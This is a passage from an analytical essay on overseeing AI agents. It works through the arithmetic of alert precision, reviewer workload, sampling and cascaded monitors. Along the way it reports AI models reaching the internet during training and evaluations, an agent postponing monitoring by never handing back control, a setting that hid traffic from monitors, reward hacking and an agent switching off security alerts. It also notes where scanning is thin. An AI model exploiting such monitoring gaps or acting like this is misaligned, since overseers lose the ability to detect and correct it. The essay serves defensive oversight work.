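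OMB's complaint about vast quantities of data is weaker when the data is text. If one network link carries an average of 1 gigabit per second, 72 hours of packet capture comes to:

0.125 gigabytes × 259,200 seconds = 32,400 gigabytes, or about 32 terabytes

The invented company's agents would need more than four years to write that much. Federal agencies also had to combine logs from many kinds of equipment, and the 2021 rules specified details as small as the timestamp format. A language model can read an agent's transcript without anyone first writing a rule for each format, so making old records usable should take less work. It will still take some, particularly when agents fake tool calls or one task is spread over hundreds of transcripts.

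Help Net Security reports that CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, separate from the original record, and wants agencies to preserve the link between the two so that someone can check or challenge the result. An AI company should do the same with its monitors. If it keeps a monitor's summary but deletes the transcript, an investigator can't find out whether the monitor misread it.

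Developers also have the advantage of controlling the agents they monitor. A developer that runs its own agents can build logging into the harness, give every agent its own credentials, and refuse to start a session unless the recorder is working. The NSA, by contrast, was looking for people who had every reason to hide and who used networks run by companies. Federal agencies had to add logging to equipment they had bought over many years, some of which couldn't produce logs at all. Anthropic's unlogged employee and unmonitored contractor platforms show that a developer can have this control without using it everywhere. A deployer that rents a model has less control, and neither the developer nor the deployer controls the websites an agent visits.

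Stopping an agent is also less disruptive than stopping Target's tills would have been in the busiest weeks of the year. A developer can pause a test, keep its state and restart it an hour later, usually with little loss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts takes advantage of this. At Target, two days passed between the first such alert and the first theft of data, so the same rule would probably have been fast enough.

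## How human review capacity limits useful data

Responders can realistically meet a 30-minute deadline only if they aren't busy with hundreds of other alerts. Since almost all sessions are harmless, the number of alerts depends mainly on how often the monitor flags harmless ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the invented company installs a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 bad sessions. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Its precision, the share of alerts that are truly bad, is:

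9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The general formula follows the same steps. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then b × r is the share of all sessions that are bad and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are harmless and flagged:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Reducing false positives would improve precision much more than increasing recall would. A monitor that kept its 90% recall but cut its false positive rate to 0.1% would have a precision of about 8%. Catching all 10 bad sessions without reducing false positives would still give a precision of only 1%.

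The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and forget how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a system that produced a million audit records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

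The invented company allows 30 minutes per alert, which is enough to read the flagged passage and the steps around it, though not the whole transcript. The day's 1,009 alerts need about 504 hours. The 20 reviewers have 160 hours, enough for 320 alerts. If 9 of those are real, the team has room for 311 false ones:

311 ÷ 99,990 ≈ 0.31%

The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.31% before the team can judge every alert. Even then, a reviewer would review about 36 alerts for each real problem.

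The company could get there by making the monitor stricter, though it would probably miss more. If the stricter setting cut recall from 90% to 70%, the monitor would flag 7 bad sessions a day, and reviewers would have time to open all 7. Under the looser setting, they would have time for only 320 of 1,009 alerts. If they picked at random, they would open about 3 of the 9 real ones, fewer than under the stricter setting despite the higher recall.

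Reviewers can save some time because false alerts often share a cause. If a new software tool sets off 400 of the day's alerts, a reviewer can investigate a few and dismiss the rest together. The remaining 609 would still take about 305 hours to review, and she would also dismiss any alerts from a real attack that used the same tool.

### Why delays start before the team is full

At a 1% false positive rate, the company has 689 alerts left over every day. After 30 days it has a backlog of 20,670, which is 65 days of work for the whole team. Reviewers who took alerts in order of arrival would reach the alerts from day 30 more than two months late. It would be sensible to start with the most severe alerts instead, but then reviewers would never read the least severe ones. The backlog would grow at the same rate either way, and would keep growing as long as alerts arrived faster than the team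 could review them.

Delays also build up when the team can keep up on average. Alerts come in bunches, and some take much longer than others. Reviewers have nothing to do in a quiet hour, but they can't save that hour for a busy afternoon. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer who receives alerts at random times and whose review times vary widely:

average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

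Load is the share of the reviewer's time that the alerts need. The table applies the formula to 30-minute reviews. Its last column shows how long the full team of 20 would take to clear the 689 alerts left unread after a faulty update pushed the false positive rate to 1% for one day.

| Load | Average wait with one reviewer | Time for the team to recover from one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 4 days |
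| 80% | 2 hours | 11 days |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 22 days |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 43 days |
| 99% | 49.5 hours | 215 days |

On ordinary days, alerts wait much less time when 20 reviewers share one queue than when a reviewer works alone, because one of the 20 is usually about to finish. A surge in alerts is a bigger danger to the team. At 95% load, it can handle only 16 extra alerts a day, so a backlog of 689 takes weeks to clear. A real incident involving hundreds of agents could cause a similar surge, just as a quick response matters most.

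A false positive rate of 0.31% is therefore too high in practice. To keep the load at 80%, the company could allow only 256 alerts a day, a rate of about 0.25%.

### Whether more data makes oversight worse

More data can make oversight worse, as critics of broad recording sometimes claim, but only if it generates alerts or reviewers have to look through it. A stored transcript that nobody scans takes up none of the reviewers' time.

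Even then, an ideal ranking would prevent the harm. Suppose software could calculate the exact probability that each alert was real and showed reviewers the 320 most likely. A new data source would add alerts, but each would replace one of the 320 only if it was more likely to be real. The expected number of real problems among the 320 would therefore stay the same or rise.

Real rankings are much less reliable, especially when the alerts come from different monitors whose scores aren't comparable. Suppose the company has achieved its 0.31% rate, so reviewers judge 320 alerts a day and 9 are real. It then adds a monitor for network records, which flags 500 sessions a day, including the one bad session that the transcript monitor misses. The company now has 820 alerts, 10 of them real. If reviewers pick 320 at random, they will open:

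320 × 10 ÷ 820 ≈ 3.9 real alerts

That is fewer than half as many as before, even though the monitors together now flag every bad session. The loss comes from the 195 or so places that the network alerts take in the day's reading:

change in real alerts opened = places taken × (precision of new alerts − precision of displaced alerts)

About 0.2% of the network alerts are real, compared with 2.8% of the transcript alerts they displace, so the company loses about 5 real alerts a day. More data makes oversight worse when it leads reviewers to read alerts that are less likely to be real than the ones they would otherwise have read. The company would lose nothing if reviewers finished the transcript alerts before starting on the network ones. The formula counts every problem equally, so a company might accept a lower total if the new source found much more serious problems.

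An organisation often can't tell in advance how precise a new source will be. It could reserve a tenth of its reading for the source, here 32 alerts a day, but reviewers would then miss about one real alert a day from the old source. After ten days they would have judged 320 network alerts and probably found one real problem or none. The organisation would learn that the source was weak, but would have only a rough estimate of its precision.

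New data can also slow each review. If checking network records raises the time per alert from 30 minutes to 40, the team can judge only 240 alerts a day instead of 320. To catch as many real problems as before, reviewers would have to recognise them a third more often, for example in 80% of the real alerts they review instead of 60%.

The same records can reduce reviewers' work if software uses them to rule out alerts. Suppose network records show that 700 of the 1,009 sessions flagged by the monitor with a 1% false positive rate sent nothing outside the company, and that this is enough to dismiss them. The remaining 309 alerts need about 155 hours, so the team can judge them all. But the rule could also dismiss a real problem that left no trace on the network, such as an agent deleting files.

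Critics are right that poorly ranked alerts and crowded screens are problems, but that is a weak argument against keeping records that never raise an alert.

### Rare problems and tired reviewers

People are worse at noticing things they seldom see. The arithmetic so far has ignored this by assuming that reviewers recognise every real alert they open. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, partly because they gave up sooner on each image when tools were rare. In the invented company, 0.9% of alerts are real under the looser setting. If its reviewers also missed 30% of real problems, they would recognise only about 6 of the 9, even if they had time to open every alert.

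Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses went away when people could correct their last answer, so many may have been hasty button presses. Wolfe's group then used more realistic images of luggage and found that letting people correct an answer didn't solve the problem. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that professionals were also affected when they added test cases to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when half the cases they saw had cancer.

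Reviewers of an agent's transcript read text rather than images, and they usually start with an explanation from the monitor. The closest comparison is probably an email experiment that Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock published in 2018. Each participant handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

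Organisations can plant known problems among the alerts so that reviewers encounter problems more often. Wolfe and his colleagues found in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. AI companies already have suitable material. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. If the invented company added 20 of these to its 320 daily alerts, the share of alerts worth catching would rise from 2.8% to 8.5%. Reviewing them would take 10 hours a day, and would also show how often reviewers open a bad session and miss the problem.

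False alerts also cause what security teams call alert fatigue. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it is dangerous when 99% of alarms are false. For a 2022 study, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21. Analysts told them that many alarms correctly identified unusual events with legitimate explanations. A better detector would still raise these alarms unless it also had information about the organisation, such as that a certain team copies a large database every Friday.

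AI monitors seem to have the same difficulty. Diario TI (2026), an IT news site, reports that a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents. DeepMind did not regard these events as signs of hostile intent. Some may still have needed fixing, since an agent can delete the wrong files by mistake. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts as a true alert before it can measure its monitor's precision.

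*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who use agents, held in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning. They relied instead on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. One reason may be that they gave agents small tasks, so it was easier to wait and check the result.

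Developers also found it hard to check the result, because there was so much code and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. When they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts. Many took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did. One developer approved every line, while another was happy to let agents "run wild" on a prototype.

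Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed, and all the participants had chosen to use agents regularly. The interviews can't show how common these habits are, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count the person who started a session as its monitor, even when that person is an expert with the full log on screen.

### Published review volumes and delays

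Anthropic's second-stage filter removes false positives from its monitors' flags and passes about 50 sessions a week to its AI control researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Reviewing these sessions would take 25 hours at 30 minutes each. If they were as long as the invented company's sessions and the researchers read them in full, the review would take 125 hours, or about a week's work for three people. The invented company's team could judge 1,600 alerts in five days.

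The weekly figure of about 50 doesn't show how much Anthropic's researchers could read if the filter sent them more. It may also be out of date, since Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring. If the figure stays near 50, the filter will have to be more selective, because it will draw from a larger pool.

Anthropic's initial search for cybersecurity incidents missed some transcripts of agents with internet access. The company found them only in August, while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and this first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Reviewing those at 30 minutes each would take 2,300 people a year, assuming each worked 2,000 hours. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and the search found the four known incidents again.

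People can respond quickly to a few urgent alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed internal coding sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its successor, in which people respond after several automated layers. In September, a model in training used a misconfigured server to reach the internet. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is one successful case, which OpenAI chose to publish. Outside frontier training, its alerts reach staff only during business hours.

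Diario TI reports that METR examined Anthropic's August risk report and noted that human review ran days behind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, so METR didn't time the reviews itself. A delay of several days matters little if reviewers want to learn how models behave or improve a monitor, but it is far too long if they are supposed to stop an attack. METR concluded that the risk was low mostly because of the models' limited capabilities, so a delay Anthropic can tolerate now may become dangerous with a later model.

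Some problems take much longer to detect. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company detected it on September 28, 72 days later, according to Diario TI. More reviewers would have helped only if a monitor had raised an alert.

Agents are also likely to produce work faster than companies hire people to check it. AI already generates half of new code at Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions, while companies employ fewer human researchers who could review them.

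Automation could also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that it may free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and that AI systems leave much fuller records than human researchers do. But companies may use the free time to build more capable models, and may decline to pay for oversight they could perform. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track how staff spend their time and to check afterwards how well their oversight worked.

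For the invented company, growth makes the arithmetic harsher than it first appears. Suppose its agents run eight times as many sessions, 800,000 a day, with the same base rate and the same 20 reviewers. At 90% recall, the monitor flags 72 bad sessions, which leaves room for 248 false alerts among 799,920 harmless sessions:

248 ÷ 799,920 ≈ 0.031%

The company needs a false positive rate ten times lower than before, because the real alerts now take up more of the reviewers' day. Without a better monitor, it would have to hire another 140 reviewers.

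### Limits that slow or pause agents

An organisation that can't review its agents' work fast enough can slow the agents down. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. A capacity limit directly addresses this failure by tying the amount of agent activity to the number of alerts people can judge. In the simplest version, the harness starts no new sessions once the review queue reaches a fixed length.

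This limit would be very disruptive with a poor monitor. At a false positive rate of 1%, the invented company would use up its 320 reviews after about 32,000 sessions, so the limit would block two-thirds of the day's work. A limit that covered only sessions that can change important systems or contact outsiders would be easier to accept. If 10,000 of the daily sessions are of this kind, the monitor will flag about 100 of them. Reviewers can judge those in 50 hours, and the harness can hold back new sessions of this kind if the queue gets too long. The other 90,000 sessions would run without a limit, and the team would use its remaining 110 hours to judge roughly a quarter of the alerts from them.

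Another option is to pause only the flagged agent until someone has judged the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does roughly this for its most severe alerts. If the invented company paused the agent for every alert from its 1% monitor, it would add 689 paused sessions to its backlog each day, nearly all of them harmless. Staff would be under great pressure to turn off the pause, as Target's staff reportedly turned off automatic deletion.

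A limit also has to control what the agents can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent, from an effective gate, whose decision changes what the system can do next. If a full queue only sends a manager a warning, the agents will keep working.

Repeated attempts can also overload a queue. Jarmak describes how computer systems that retry failed work without restriction add to the load just when capacity has dropped, and recommends limiting new work and keeping some capacity in reserve. The same logic applies to reviewers. If each review has a one in four chance of sending the work back to the agent, which revises it and submits it again, an item needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 1.33, reviews. A team that can do 320 reviews a day can then accept only 240 new items a day.

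Anthropic's training pause this summer shows that a leading developer will sometimes let expensive work wait for human review. The company stopped its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks while it built a new classifier. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them manually. The pause was a temporary response to incidents rather than a permanent limit linked to queue length.

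Such limits are easiest to enforce when one organisation runs all the agents. In the shared and open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, a company can slow its own agents but not the outside agents that send them requests. It can refuse or delay those requests, but this may only move the queue to someone else's system.

Managers can also get around a capacity limit by making the monitor less sensitive. This is the quickest way to shorten a queue that is stopping profitable work, but it lets more bad sessions through. A short queue can mean that the team is coping well or that the monitor has stopped raising alerts, so the company should regularly add synthetic attacks to the sessions the monitor scans and count how many reach a reviewer.

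## Choosing what to read by sampling

Synthetic attacks show whether a monitor catches the problems its designers thought of. To learn what else is in the sessions that raised no alert, reviewers have to read a sample of them, since they can't read them all.

If an organisation records every session but reads only a sample, it can draw another sample for as long as it keeps the records, perhaps with a better monitor, whereas it can never recover sessions it didn't record. Anthropic admits that before this summer's incidents it generally ran automated reviews of evaluations on only "a sample of transcripts after the fact". Those reviews didn't reveal the breaches, but the other transcripts still existed, so the company could later search about 481 million transcripts, as Stan reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). If Anthropic had recorded only a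 random 0.2% of its transcripts, and each of the four cyber incidents took up one transcript, the chance of recording at least one of them would have been about 0.8%.

Sampling what is recorded makes more sense for bulky material than for text. The invented company could save one layer of activations for one session in 1,000, which would take 41 gigabytes a day instead of 41 terabytes.

### Random, risk-weighted and after-the-fact selection

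In random sampling, every session has the same chance of selection. The invented company's reviewers can read 64 full sessions a day, and 0.01% of sessions are bad, so they should expect to find:

64 × 0.0001 = 0.0064 bad sessions a day

That is about one every 156 days, and about 1,560 bad sessions will have taken place in that time. But with random sampling, nobody has to guess what a bad session looks like, so reviewers can find behaviour that no monitor was built to detect.

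Risk-weighted sampling gives some sessions a higher chance than others. The company might treat the 10,000 daily sessions that can change important systems or contact outsiders as high-risk, and the other 90,000 as low-risk. Suppose 8 of the day's 10 bad sessions are high-risk. If reviewers read 55 high-risk sessions and 9 low-risk ones, they should expect to find:

8 × (55 ÷ 10,000) + 2 × (9 ÷ 90,000) ≈ 0.044 bad sessions a day

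They would now find one about every 23 days without reading more than before. But the sample no longer represents all the company's sessions, so reviewers can't simply count what they find in it.

Say they want to know how often agents try another way in after a website refuses them. In 100 days they read 5,500 high-risk sessions, of which 550 contain the behaviour, and 900 low-risk sessions, of which 9 do. The raw share is 559 out of 6,400, or 8.7%. This is far too high, because most of the sample came from the small group where the behaviour is common. To correct it, they divide 1 by each case's chance of selection and add up the results:

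estimated number of cases = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the cases found

A high-risk session had a 0.55% chance of selection, so each high-risk case stands for about 182 sessions. A low-risk session had a 0.01% chance, so each low-risk case stands for 10,000:

550 × 182 + 9 × 10,000 ≈ 190,000

The company ran 10 million sessions in those 100 days, so the estimated rate is 1.9%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. It is unbiased: if reviewers drew many samples in the same way, the average of their estimates would approach the true number. A session with a 1 in 182 chance of selection counts as 182 if it is in the sample and as 0 otherwise, so on average it counts as 1. This works only if the company knows each session's chance of selection and no session has a chance of zero.

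An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in any one sample. About 200 of the 1,000 bad sessions in those 100 days would be low-risk, and reviewers would have only a 2% chance of reading even one of them. If they did read one, it would add 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the true total. Risk weighting is therefore good for finding bad sessions where the company expects them, but it gives a poor count of bad sessions elsewhere.

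After-the-fact sampling decides whether to keep a session once it has ended. Engineers who run large websites call this tail sampling and use it to keep requests that failed or were unusually slow. The invented company could keep every session in which a website refused a request, plus a random 1% of the rest. In the estimator, each session with a refusal would count as 1 and each of the others as 100. The company would have to hold every session until it ended, but this takes little space. If sessions last an hour on average, about 4,200 are open at once, with less than a gigabyte of text in total.

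The weakness is that a session may not look suspicious until later. When the meeting agent saved a hidden instruction to its memory on Monday, nothing had gone wrong yet, so the company would probably have discarded that transcript. A session may also never end. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research found that in an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system, an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. A harness can avoid this by deciding whether to keep the transcript every hour, as well as at the end of the session.

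### What a sample with no bad sessions shows

Most random samples of the invented company's sessions will contain nothing bad, and reviewers need to know how much comfort to take from that. If a share p of all sessions is bad, the chance that n random sessions include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 3,000 sampled sessions is bad, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of samples of that size would contain a bad session. The team needs 47 days to read that many sessions, and the result still allows for 100 bad sessions a day, ten times the real number.

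The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 0.14%. Experienced staff do miss problems. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed flawed training environments as false positives after automated monitors flagged them.

Anthropic took a much smaller sample after Claude Sonnet 5 had checked the contractors' 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read a sample of 30 from the deliberate attempts and all of the remaining 62, and found nothing worse than a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

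If Anthropic chose the 30 at random from the 378, the formula gives an upper limit of about 10%, so roughly 35 of the 378 could have been concerning. Reading only a small sample of these was sensible, since testers ask dangerous questions on purpose. There is much more uncertainty about the exchanges that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Even if staff had read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing concerning, the upper limit would have been 0.1%, or about 133,000 concerning exchanges.

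### The chance of touching an incident

An incident often involves several sessions, and reading any one of them may be enough to uncover it. If the incident has k sessions and each has a chance s of selection, then:

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For an incident of 20 sessions, a 0.2% sample has a 3.9% chance of touching it, while a 25% sample has a 99.7% chance. The formula can also be turned round to find how big an incident must be for a 95% chance:

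k = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − s) ≈ 3 ÷ s

At 0.2%, the answer is about 1,500 sessions.

How precisely a sample measures a rate depends on the number of sessions read, but its chance of including a session from a particular incident depends on the share read. If reviewers find no problems in a sample of 3,000 sessions, the upper limit on the problem rate is 0.1%, whether the sample came from 100,000 sessions or 100 million. The chance that the sample includes at least one session from a 20-session incident is 46% in the first case and 0.06% in the second. As companies run more agents, a review team of fixed size can still measure common behaviour equally well, but it becomes less likely to come across any given incident.

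### Anthropic's scan rates in July 2026

Anthropic has disclosed how much of its internal traffic its offline monitors scanned as of mid-July. The rates below come from the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Several apply to tool calls or completions (the text a model produces in one call), so the last two columns, which apply the formulas, measure an incident in those units. "Extended thinking" is Anthropic's name for chain of thought.

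| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scanned | Chance of touching an incident of 20 | Size needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking completions from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All | 100% | 1 |
| Extended-thinking completions with signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% | 64% | 59 |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% | 99.7% | 11 |
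| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 3.9% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 0.4% | About 15,000 |

These figures show that Anthropic covered its most common agents well and its less usual traffic hardly at all. The July cyber incidents fell in the 0.2% row. The full scan in the first row is also limited because the monitor doesn't see the prompt. Its input might show an agent's decision to delete some files but not whether the employee had asked for that.

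The chance that a sample catches an incident depends heavily on how much of the incident a monitor can recognise from one call. If each of 20 bad sessions has 100 calls and every call shows the harm, a 0.2% sample has a 98% chance of including at least one call that shows it. If only one call in each session shows the harm, the chance is 3.9%. A monitor that reads prompts can recognise more from one call, because the prompt of a late call also contains the earlier steps. That is probably why about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reached this monitor at some point, although it sampled no type of traffic at more than 25%.

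Outsiders can't combine the rows into one figure for all of Anthropic. The company says most of its high-risk internal use happens where its monitors operate, but as Diario TI points out, it gives no percentages. The rates also date from before Anthropic extended its offline monitoring.

BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August the offline system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. This newer figure is harder to use because it combines flags from traffic scanned at different rates. At July's rates, a flag from traffic scanned at 0.2% would represent 500 similar cases, and one from traffic scanned at 25% would represent only four. Anthropic could make such figures much more informative by publishing the number of flags and the scan rate for each type of traffic.

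### When the draws aren't independent

The formulas assume independent draws, so that selecting one session doesn't affect another's chance. Suppose a company draws 30 whole accounts with 100 sessions each. It has 3,000 sessions to read, but they contain less information than 3,000 separate draws, because sessions from one account tend to be alike. Survey statisticians allow for this with a correction:

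effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of sessions per account, and ρ measures how alike an account's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than sessions from different accounts) to 1 (identical). The 3,000 sessions are equivalent to about 275 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to 30 if ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.1, the upper limit from a clean sample rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Drawing whole accounts can also lower the chance of sampling an incident. If all 20 bad sessions belong to one account, a 0.2% sample of accounts has a 0.2% chance of including any of them, compared with 3.9% if sessions are drawn separately. But if the account is drawn, reviewers see all 20 sessions together and may notice a pattern that no single session would reveal. A good compromise is to draw sessions separately and, whenever one looks odd, read the account's other sessions, though this requires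 the company to have kept them.

Incidents can also be concentrated in one type of traffic. A company might scan half of its traffic at 25% and the other half at 0.2%, an average of 12.6%. If an incident's 20 sessions are spread randomly and evenly over both halves, there is a 93% chance that at least one is scanned. If all 20 are in the same half, and either half is equally likely, the average chance is only 52%.

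This matters for the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from certain reversible threats inside the company is likely to be mitigated. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out the steps: a model trying to cause harm would probably make several attempts, many would occur in monitored traffic, monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic could then respond. This is the same reasoning as in the formula, and it is sound if there are many attempts and they are spread out, but much weaker if they all fall in the 0.2% traffic. The argument must also be limited to reversible threats, because by the time a monitor catches one attempt in 20, the others may have succeeded.

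In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that dangerous behaviour would stand out from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. To account for this, the formula needs to multiply the chance of selecting an attempt by the chance of recognising it. If monitors and reviewers recognised one in ten of the dangerous attempts they read, a 25% sample would catch only 2.5% of them, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts would fall from 99.7% to 40%.

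An agent may be able to change its own chance of selection. Diario TI reports that when METR's David Rein tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, he found that changing one setting in an agent's environment made monitors much less likely to see the traffic. No formula can correct for that unless the company knows about it. A harness should therefore sample with software that the agent can't reach.

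### Common behaviour, monitor checks and rare disasters

Sampling is very good at measuring common behaviours. If the invented company's reviewers read 1,000 random sessions, which takes about 16 days, and find a behaviour in 50 of them, they can estimate the rate at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. They could repeat this after a new model arrives to see whether the rate has changed much.

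A much smaller sample is enough to discover a common habit. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks with no mention of a reviewer, and undid three days of training as a result. If a habit like this appears in 1% of runs, a random sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Reviewers can also use random samples to check monitors. They can measure precision by judging a random selection of alerts. To measure recall, they have to look for missed cases in unflagged sessions, which works well if the behaviour is common. For example, agents tried another way in after a refusal in 1.9% of sessions. If a monitor catches 90% of those, 3,000 random unflagged sessions will contain about 6 missed cases. If it catches only half, they will contain about 29, and reviewers can easily tell the difference.

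The same check is nearly useless for the company's 10 bad sessions a day. In 3,000 unflagged sessions, reviewers should expect 0.03 missed cases at 90% recall and 0.15 at 50% recall. They would most likely find none either way, so synthetic attacks are a better test for monitors that look for rare problems.

Anthropic's cyber incidents show how poorly sampling catches rare, severe events. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found three incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If the incidents occurred in three separate runs, a random 0.2% sample (282 runs) would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to review 63% of the runs, or about 89,000, which saves little work compared with scanning them all.

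thezvi uses the same incidents to question whether Anthropic would notice if its models began to misbehave badly, since it noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted the review. That is a fair criticism, though thezvi describes all 141,006 runs as having open access to the internet, whereas Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it.

Sampling runs from every partner might have helped. According to Stan, one outside partner built all four evaluations that Anthropic eventually identified. The breaches were rare, but the internet access left open by mistake was part of the test environment, so signs of it could have appeared in many runs. If Anthropic's staff had read ten runs from each partner's evaluations, they would almost certainly have missed the breaches, but they might well have noticed an agent getting a reply from a real website.

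## How automated monitors raise the limit

Sampling usually misses rare, severe events, so an organisation that worries about them has to scan every session. The best monitors cost too much to run on everything, and cheap ones raise more false alarms than people can handle. Engineers therefore build cascades, in which a cheap monitor scans everything and more expensive ones check only what it flags.

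### The steps of a cascade

The first monitor is usually a probe. The agent's model produces thousands of activations for every token anyway, and a simple probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + constant

Engineers set the weights in advance by training the probe on examples of good and bad behaviour. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 10 billion. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a roundup of research papers, therefore puts the extra computation for probes near zero. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside the model of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing its task. Goodfire's probes can detect this signal as the model works.

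Probes are cheap, but long sessions make false alarms hard to control. Suppose the invented company flagged a session whenever any of its 50,000 tokens scored too high. If errors on different tokens were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per session would require a rate per token of about:

0.01 ÷ 50,000 = 1 in 5 million

In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to err together, so the real requirement is less strict. Engineers can also average the scores over a passage.

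Next, a language model reads the text of the sessions that the probe flagged. Unlike the probe, which gives only a score, it can assess an action in light of the instructions behind it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to include notifications from monitoring systems. Without the user's instruction, a monitor might report this misunderstanding as sabotage.

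An investigating agent then gathers more evidence on the sessions that still look bad, for example from the monitored agent's other transcripts or the network logs. Finally, a person reads the investigating agent's report, checks it against the records and decides what to do.

### How a second monitor shortens the queue

Suppose the invented company's probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the day's 100,000 sessions, it passes on 9.5 of the 10 bad ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The model-based monitor then recognises 90% of the bad sessions it sees and wrongly passes on 2% of the harmless ones:

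bad sessions: 10 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 8.55

harmless sessions: 99,990 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 20

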